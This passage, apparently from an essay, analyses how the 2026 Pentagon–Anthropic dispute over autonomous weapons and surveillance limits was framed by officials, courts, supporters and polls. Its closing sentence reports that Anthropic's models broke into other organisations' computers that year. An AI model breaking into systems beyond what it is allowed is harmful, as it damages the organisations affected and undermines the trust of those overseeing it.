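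Conservative coverage left misalignment out too. *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026) presented the case as one about a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with military operations. Jungherr and colleagues had nearly completed a nine-country survey when the dispute broke out, and they likewise describe a conflict between civilian rules for AI and a state's wish to run its own security policy.

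Trump and Hegseth did more to blur the issues. Trump called Anthropic an "out-of-control, Radical Left AI company", using a phrase for its managers that usually describes machines. Hegseth accused it of hiding behind "effective altruism", a charitable movement in which many people worry about extinction from AI. Amodei's case against autonomous weapons did not depend on that worry. It was a much more ordinary claim about faulty equipment, but Hegseth's accusation gave people who find talk of extinction absurd a reason to dismiss it. The American official Christopher Ford had done the same in 2020 by invoking Skynet.

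Hegseth also said that Anthropic's terms would never outweigh the "safety" of American troops, while Amodei had refused to supply a product that would put those troops at risk. Hegseth was worried that a weapon might stop working when soldiers needed it, whereas Amodei was worried that it might hit the wrong people.

Anthropic's supporters in court included retired military officers, 149 former judges, civil liberties groups, and Catholic theologians and ethicists, and their concerns varied. Thirty-eight people who work on AI told Lin that punishing Anthropic would discourage open debate among those who best understand the potential for "catastrophic misuse", and they did not warn about a machine rebellion either.

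The dispute's effect on wider public opinion is harder to judge. Quinnipiac asked Americans about AI and military targets in March, after the break, but one poll can't show whether the dispute changed anyone's mind. People can also oppose a military use of AI without thinking a company should be able to forbid it.

Amodei wanted Congress to set the limits, according to a transcript of his 28 February interview (The Singju Post, 2026). That would answer Hegseth's complaint about unelected executives, but legislators would have to choose between the arguments that Anthropic had combined. Those worried about reliability could require tests and let weapons that passed operate without human approval, while those worried about tyranny would have to require that approval however well the weapons performed. Congress would need a separate law on warrants to stop officials from buying Americans' location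 data.

The dispute probably made the differences between these problems clearer to people who read Amodei's statement or Lin's order. People who learned only that Anthropic had stood up for "AI safety" could easily make the mistake of judging how well a company controls its models by its military contracts. Anthropic kept its limits on weapons and surveillance, but its models still broke into other organisations' computers that year.
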